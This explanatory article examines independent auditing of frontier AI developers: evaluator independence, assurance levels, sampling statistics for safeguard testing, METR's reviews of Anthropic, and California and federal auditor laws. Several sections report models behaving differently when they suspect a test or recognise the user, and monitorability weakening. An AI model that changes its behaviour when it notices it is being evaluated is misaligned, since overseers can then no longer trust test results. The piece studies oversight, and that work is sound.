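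The case for secrecy is weakest for the fact that something was redacted. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from a statement such as "OpenAI removed two paragraphs that affect our confidence in this conclusion." If a contract forbids even that statement, the term probably protects the developer's reputation more than its technology.

### Working inside for a long time

The longer evaluators work at a developer, the more they learn and the more they may come to think like its staff, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. They use its laptops, eat with its researchers and hear every day how hard the problems are. An evaluator who has watched a team struggle for months to fix a monitor may find it unkind to write that the monitor doesn't work.

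Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing examiners permanently inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't decline to renew the arrangement, whereas METR is there by agreement.

Charnock and colleagues recommend rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture, in which an evaluator starts to serve the company's interests. The drawback is that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. METR could limit this problem by replacing two of its six people at Anthropic every four months. Each person would stay for a year, and four of the six would already know the systems whenever newcomers arrived. With about 25 technical staff, METR could do this for a little over three years before sending anyone back.

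Colleagues who have never worked at the developer could also challenge a draft before METR publishes it, but to do that properly they would need a contract that lets them see the evidence. Both this and rotation would expose the developer's secrets to more people. Anthropic's willingness to give up some confidentiality for a more independent report would be a fairly good test of how much it wants one.

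## Judging what an evaluator's report shows and what changed after it

Even an evaluator with good access and full control over its report can't stop other people from overstating its findings. Suppose a team of biologists spends three weeks trying to get Larch to give a novice effective help with a dangerous virus, and all 300 attempts fail. They report that they found no evidence that Larch gives such help to people using methods like theirs. Larch's developer then announces that independent experts have confirmed that Larch is safe.

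The biologists' conclusion goes only a little beyond their 300 attempts. The developer's claim also covers hacking, loss of control, future updates to Larch and attackers who have more than three weeks, and the biologists tested none of these. Readers of a system card can often find such a gap by looking up the evaluator's own report and comparing what its staff did, what they concluded and what the company infers from their work. If the evaluator published no report, readers have only the company's summary.

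Some evaluators run no tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. A review like that can catch errors in the reasoning but not in the data. The three METR researchers said so at the top and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could still truthfully tell a customer that METR had reviewed its case.

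### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making such differences visible by labeling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of a model and its written reasoning, plus some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
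| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, decision records and interviews | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; every model, all relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
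| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception | New methods of evasion; hardware that someone tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's sample conclusions show how much more an auditor can claim at level 2 than at level 1, and only the level 2 conclusion addresses adherence. At level 1, an auditor might write that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it might write that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

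In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. It recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get more work if companies follow these recommendations. The cost estimates are loose, but they suggest that the price of an audit isn't the main obstacle. A level 2 audit would cost Larch's developer about as much as it earns from Larch in a day, but delaying a release for months to wait for the result would cost far more.

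An audit's level describes the work done, not how the model performed, so a model could do badly in a level 2 audit and well in a level 1 audit. The label also goes out of date. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion once those assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model.

Few assessments fit the scale neatly. SecureBio spent four business days with Astra, less than the few weeks a level 1 assessment usually takes. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data this autumn, which comes close to level 2 in time and access, but it was studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, not whether Anthropic followed its framework.

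### No failures in 300 trials

An auditor at any level can test only a sample of what a model might do. The biologists saw no failures of Larch's safeguards in 300 trials, where a failure means that Larch gave them working help. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The biologists can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

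A rate of 1% still allows 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number could be zero, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish zero from several thousand. To show with the same confidence that Larch fails less than once in a million uses, the biologists would need about three million trials. Attackers can also keep trying, and they may need to succeed only once. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once.

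The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If the biologists wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, and Larch responds the same way to all ten versions, they effectively have 30 trials. With no failures, they can then rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If the software that scores Larch's answers detects only half of the failures, 300 independent trials with no recorded failures rule out rates above 2%, not 1%.

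It also assumes that the million real uses resemble the trials. Real users write in other languages, return to a subject over several weeks and give Larch tools that the biologists never connected. No formula can correct for these differences. More troublingly, the model might detect a difference and change its behavior in response.

### Models that notice who is asking

In August 2026 Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues on whether models treat people differently depending on who they seem to be. The researchers presented Claude with 280 users through Claude Code, which shows the model the email address on a user's account. A quarter of the users were well-known AI figures, many of them safety researchers. Another quarter had the same employers but invented names. The rest were celebrities from outside AI and, as a baseline, ordinary Americans.

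The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline harmful requests. With the well-known AI figures, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and graded slightly more harshly.

Those averages are small, but the differences for some people were much larger. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious if it seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely if it seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. It lowered the model's stated confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

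The models seldom mentioned any of this. In the main runs, Claude's visible reasoning referred to a recognisable user in 0.84% of trials and to a possible test in 1.5%. Older models from several companies had mentioned them far more often. An evaluator who relied on a model's reasoning would probably have missed the effect.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these scenarios. They are more worried about what the result means for testing, since many tests of a model's alignment use invented people and companies and could miss behaviour that only a real, important person would trigger. Conversely, an evaluator who logs in with a work address may be revealing who is asking, and may see behaviour that ordinary users don't. Evaluators could easily check for this by running the same test under staff names and ordinary names and publishing both results.

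Models can suspect they are being tested far more often in tests of alignment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI tested a different model on different tasks, so its figure doesn't contradict the 1.5%.

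Suppose Larch is that suspicious and always behaves well when it suspects a test. In 300 trials it would suspect a test 288 times, so only 12 trials would show how it behaves when it thinks its work is real. If it didn't fail in any of those 12, the biologists still couldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 22%. That rate would mean 220,000 failures in a million uses that Larch thinks are real, instead of 10,000.

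This is close to the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. It may also suspect tests during ordinary work, which would make its good behaviour in tests more likely to carry over. The AISI figure alone doesn't show whether either is true. But Anthropic's prospectus for investors disclosed that some models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise an evaluation, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

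Monitoring models in real use would help, but that is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Two pilot reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR accepted the company's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and had inferred from this that the risk was very low.

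METR rated the claims one by one. It agreed that the model couldn't fully automate research, but it was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explaining why. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.

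The survey had more problems than critics could see from outside. Its title referred to the safety level in question, and its introduction described it as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was labeled as being about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, since its experiments had found that they often can't.

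Fifteen of the 16 participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one never directly answered the main question. METR reported this, whereas Anthropic wrote, less accurately, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. A company could quote such an agreement and leave out the reasons for it.

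The changes afterwards were mostly to wording. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tools that employees had been asked to imagine. It published a second review that assumed both corrections, which Anthropic had yet to make, and in that review it no longer criticized how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR sensibly recommends the original review. Its expectation doesn't establish that Anthropic made the changes. The review couldn't have delayed Opus 4.6, which was already on sale when METR began.

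METR also suggested larger surveys, an answer option for probabilities below 1%, and measures that would give earlier warning of faster research. Anthropic's August report discussed the speed of research and used a revised threshold. METR may have influenced both changes, since it had sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to revise the threshold, which it was finding hard to apply, and no known document attributes either change to METR.

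SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report describes how an outsider could publish a conclusion about a risk if given the private data behind a company's finding and answers to follow-up questions. No known public document connects the review to a change at Anthropic. The company disclosed no outside assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the specialists needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon, though it gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for several other risks.

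### The speed of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026, days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published the report that could have embarrassed the company most, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

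These figures apply to tasks that are easy to grade, such as coding problems with a right answer. METR had test scores for several unreleased models, and the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to share METR's doubts about asking people how much AI helps them, although faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

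Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a single, much larger training run may have caused part of the jump in scores. Allowing for that, he put the speed-up at about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the main reason METR could show the public for its estimate, but not its main reason overall. Both may be right, and readers can't tell how much Ord's objection should lower METR's estimate.

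METR also showed how a company's true statement can leave the wrong impression. Anthropic's framework treats a doubling in the speed of progress as a threshold. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version described an overall figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. At that rate, two years of progress would take about six days longer than a year. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

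METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed Anthropic had crossed it.

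Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic and new safety measures within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

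Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. The release shows that Anthropic didn't respond to the report by withholding the models, but it isn't evidence that the company ignored METR, which had measured the speed of research and hadn't found these models too dangerous to release.

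Anthropic's position then changed substantially. Rodriguez reports that, in a filing for the share sale, the company said it had now crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was still evaluating the implications. Amodei later announced a six-week delay to new models, until January, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The company had moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

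METR may not be responsible for all of these changes. The timing is consistent with its influence, and it had publicly questioned the claim that Anthropic then abandoned. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before METR finished. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to known or suspected incidents, and the reported explanation doesn't mention METR.

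### Changes that documents connect to an evaluation

| Evaluation | What followed | Documented link |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI followed up on METR's recommendations | Yes, in METR's summary |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR expected a revised public text | Yes, but as an expectation |
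| METR on automated research, May 2026 | METR expected two corrections | Yes, but as an expectation |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in use | Yes, though the evaluators haven't verified the fixes |
| SecureBio's pilot review | No known change | None |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | No known change | None |
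| METR on the speed of research, November 2026 | Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold, moved staff and delayed new models | None known |

The only improved safeguard in the table is OpenAI's monitoring, and the evidence for the improvement is OpenAI's own statement. The two revisions at Anthropic concern text rather than safeguards. In the earlier one, METR (2026) expected the public sabotage report to become similar to a version that Anthropic had sent METR privately on 3 March. METR lists the gpt-oss review as covering both its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so the advice and the response are at least in one place. None of the evaluations has a documented link to a delayed or cancelled release.

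Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 could arguably be added to the list, since the company cited outside testers when it applied them. But it had already decided to apply them regardless of the test results.

The count could be too low. A company that receives a draft weeks before publication can fix a problem quietly, and the evaluator's contract may prevent it from describing the fix. Several of these evaluators weren't asked whether a model should go on sale, so it would be unfair to judge their work by whether a release was delayed. But companies also change their minds for many reasons unrelated to evaluators. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

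Better records would settle many of these cases with little effort. An evaluator could number its findings, and the company could publish a dated reply to each one, saying whether it accepts the finding and what it has changed. The evaluator would then check the changes and publish the results. METR's paired reviews already show which criticisms it would drop if Anthropic revised its report. A third document, written after METR had reviewed the revised report, would show whether the revisions justified dropping them.

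## Regulating the evaluators

Suppose an auditor reports that Larch's developer followed its safety framework, when the developer had cut a promised two weeks of outside testing to four days. The auditor may have been careless and never opened the access logs. It may have noticed the breach and left it out of the report to keep a client. Or it may have done competent work and been fooled by logs the developer had altered. A regulator should go easier on an auditor that was fooled, because few good firms would enter a field where one honest mistake could close them down.

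### What restrains an evaluator today

California's new rules have yet to take effect, so the main checks on an AI evaluator there are its reputation, its contracts and whoever reads its published methods. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's article, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen's failure came to light because Enron went bankrupt. A mistaken report on Larch might never lead to such a visible event, or the event might be the catastrophe the report was supposed to help prevent.

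Outsiders can rarely repeat an evaluator's work to find its mistakes sooner. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Anyone repeating the inquiry would need a similar budget and OpenAI's transcripts, and would ideally use another company's model for the analysis. When an evaluator publishes its methods, readers can look for flaws in the reasoning, as Ord did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, but they can't check data they can't see.

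Contracts help even less, because a developer has no reason to complain about an overly kind report and the public isn't a party to the contract. If the developer enforces anything, it will probably be the confidentiality clause. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

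### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Larch's developer followed its framework would presumably count, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. A test of whether Larch can help a novice make a weapon probably wouldn't, so much of what METR and SecureBio do may fall outside the law.

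A registered auditor can't accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors also can't evaluate their own earlier work. Nor can they assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. Goodfire would therefore struggle to audit the training methods it is helping OpenAI improve. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would test how strictly the agency applies the rule on relationships.

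The law is weaker on auditors who leave to work for developers. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions a ban only while they are taking part in the audit, though it covers seeking and negotiating a job as well as accepting one. That closes part of the gap Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's employment check, but an auditor could apparently still sign a lenient report and ask the developer for a job a few days later.

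Each audit report has to include:

- its scope, objectives and limitations
- the results and supporting documentation
- how to fix any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This may be the most useful rule in the law, because an investigator could use those records years later to check whether the auditor of Larch's developer had opened the logs. The auditor gives its report to the developer, but neither the digest nor the law firm mentions a duty to publish it.

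Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But people can't complain about an audit they have never seen, a problem that also weakened New York City's hiring law. The auditor's employees are much better placed to notice bad work, and AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from retaliating against employee whistleblowers.

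### A voluntary credential

The second law, SB 813, creates a credential for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, whom the agency will designate as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any audit as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Like Illinois's similar rule, this still leaves the IVO under pressure to win the next contract. An IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. That could be a problem for METR, which takes no fees from developers but relied on OpenAI for the $400,000 worth of access. The agency will have to decide whether that kind of help counts as dependence.

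When deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. An incorrect assessment alone is not a listed factor. An IVO that lost its designation could presumably continue as an ordinary registered auditor, unless its conduct had also violated AB 1405.

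The agency must convene working groups to help it develop the criteria, and the groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, but they will help decide who is qualified to assess their employers.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom moved up their deadlines. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The order doesn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory, so registration will be voluntary for auditors for the first 13 months.

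The order also directed the agency to consult national experts on four possible changes to the law. These were placing IVOs inside the developers, having frameworks and risk assessments independently verified, requiring a "kill switch" that an IVO would keep testing, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Four experts advised on the resulting report, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

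Their report differs from the order on who would set the standards. The order asked about checking developers' documents against standards an IVO had found adequate, which would have given evaluators a large say in the rules they applied. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report.

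CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that wasn't independent or expert enough. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations, rather than let developers hire their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to this idea, though it tested random assignment only alongside other reforms. Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge would make audits slightly more expensive and give developers a small reason to prefer evaluators who don't charge.

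None of this is law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. But the pledge CalMatters quotes is for "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" and doesn't mention licensing evaluators.

### What a federal verifier would have to certify

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in House committees. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

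The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework, much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough, both for models it uses internally and for those it releases.

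The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose Larch's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $4 trillion. Larch passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. Two competent IVOs might estimate that chance at 0.2% and 1% from the same evidence, and so reach opposite conclusions. No test described so far could show which was right. The IVO would also have to estimate Larch's benefits, which METR and SecureBio don't specialise in. Under this definition, a more useful model would be allowed to carry more risk.

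At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften the findings. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes were adequate. The developer would have to pass that opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. The lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest.

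The bill's section on verification doesn't itself require a developer to stop using a model after a negative opinion, but the Under Secretary could write rules that require corrective action. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

The bill is much harsher than SB 813 on an IVO that gets something wrong. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified failed the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and the failure came from the developer not making them. An IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, which could make it hard for the developer to tell which recommendations mattered.

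The same IVO would be almost completely protected from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One reason for this protection is that a nonprofit of METR's size couldn't pay a billion-dollar claim and would struggle to insure against one. But it leaves loss of its licence as the main sanction against a careless IVO, since the fines in that section apply only to developers.

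OpenAI supports part of the bill but hasn't endorsed all of it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed independent audits, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for them. The bill would give an IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, which is much more than OpenAI's November agreements give its evaluators. OpenAI could offer that access without waiting for Congress.

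The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. It doesn't list California's two auditor laws, which mainly regulate auditors rather than developers, so the bill might not preempt them.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which licenses and inspects audit firms. Its inspectors choose past audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditors did enough work to support their conclusions. The 2002 law that created the board required it to inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

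| Rules | Permission to work | How a bad audit might come to light | What happens if honest work proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Registration, compulsory from 2029 | Complaints and investigations | Probably nothing, if the auditor followed the rules |
| SB 813 | Voluntary credential | The agency's review of an IVO's conduct | Suspension is possible if the mistake casts doubt on its competence |
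| California's November recommendations | State licence | Regulators receive unredacted findings | Loss of licence is possible for lack of expertise |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal licence | The government can order an assessment to reproduce the findings | Loss of licence, unless the IVO had recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make |
| PCAOB | Registration | Scheduled inspections of past audits | Depends on whether the work met professional standards |

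None of the AI proposals clearly provides for routine inspections of past audits. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but the Under Secretary would have to decide that each recheck was needed. Virginia could still choose a different model. Its legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license IVOs, and may consider a bill in early 2027.

There is some good evidence that inspections improve financial audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments allowed American inspections and others blocked them, so he could compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who didn't. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their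 clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

Governments didn't decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, so other differences between countries could explain part of this. Extra warnings are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a nervous auditor may issue unnecessary ones. Still, all three measures moved as one would expect if auditors worked harder when someone might check.

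Inspecting the auditors of AI developers would be harder than inspecting financial auditors, because accounting has detailed standards for how much evidence an auditor needs and AI auditing doesn't yet. Inspectors also need records of the audit. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for its yearly compliance audits. An inspector who arrived two years later might find a signed conclusion and very little showing how the auditor reached it. To address this, the developer could store the auditor's notes under seal and give access only to the auditor and the inspector.

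### The case for and against a legal duty

A legal duty to commission outside assessments would give evaluators steadier demand. If several large developers each had to buy two assessments a year, evaluators could hire and train staff for that work. A developer that commissions assessments voluntarily can cancel after one harsh report. A duty would also stop developers from commissioning assessments only when they expect good publicity. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps in.

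But a developer that has to buy an assessment may choose the cheapest one the law accepts, whereas one that volunteers may at least want to know what the assessment finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit thorough enough to catch selective reporting costs much more than a limited one lasting a few weeks. If both satisfy the law, evaluators who do thorough audits will lose business.

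It's also unclear how much a required assessment could establish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it also says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are "notoriously difficult" to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Requiring assessments by law could create demand for confident certificates before anyone knows how to justify them.

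These objections apply much more strongly to certifying that a risk is acceptable than to checking adherence. Auditors already know how to compare a promise with dated records, and a law can make token audits harder by specifying which records they must examine. So there is a good case for requiring adherence audits now. Requiring an IVO to judge catastrophic risk would be easier to defend if the IVO could find the evidence insufficient, and if that finding had consequences, such as limits on the model's use until better evidence existed. Developers would reasonably object that the evidence may stay insufficient for years.

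### What a credential might do besides raise standards

Certification could protect developers in court. An unsigned summary in Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says an earlier version of the bill might have shielded developers of certified models from liability. The enacted version offers weaker protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, this makes the audit relevant whatever the auditor found.

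The law firm writing on Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the exact meaning is unclear. If Larch's developer faced a $500 million claim, an audit that lowered its chance of losing only from 40% to 36% would save it $20 million on average, many times the cost of a thorough audit. SB 813 could therefore create demand for audits without requiring them. But opposing lawyers could presumably use a harsh audit against the developer, which gives it another reason to choose a lenient auditor.

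Credentials also tend to favour large firms. Under AB 1405, an auditor has to pay an annual fee and submit a written operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because their own board already regulates them. A big accounting firm could easily meet these requirements, but they would take up more of the time of a small nonprofit such as METR. However, a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 predicted that registration would help the young industry grow.

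The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, so a group such as SecureBio could do the biology without getting its own licence. The specialist would still have to meet the same rules on conflicts, qualifications and confidentiality for that work. If only two or three IVOs got licences, the government might hesitate to revoke one, because some developers would be left without an assessor. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

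Rules could also entrench today's methods. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept work done for substantially similar requirements if it also meets the new ones. This saves money, but standards written for ordinary software may barely address models that behave differently when their inputs look like a test. The law does require regular reviews of the criteria.

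Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think it handles this better. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing IVOs keeps the system flexible because the law doesn't contain detailed technical standards. Fathom likes that competing IVOs could improve their methods, and that an IVO could lose its licence if its work didn't hold up. The bill would also require the government to revoke a licence when new technology made an IVO's methods obsolete. But each developer would hire its own IVO, so IVOs could compete by being lenient as well as by doing good work.
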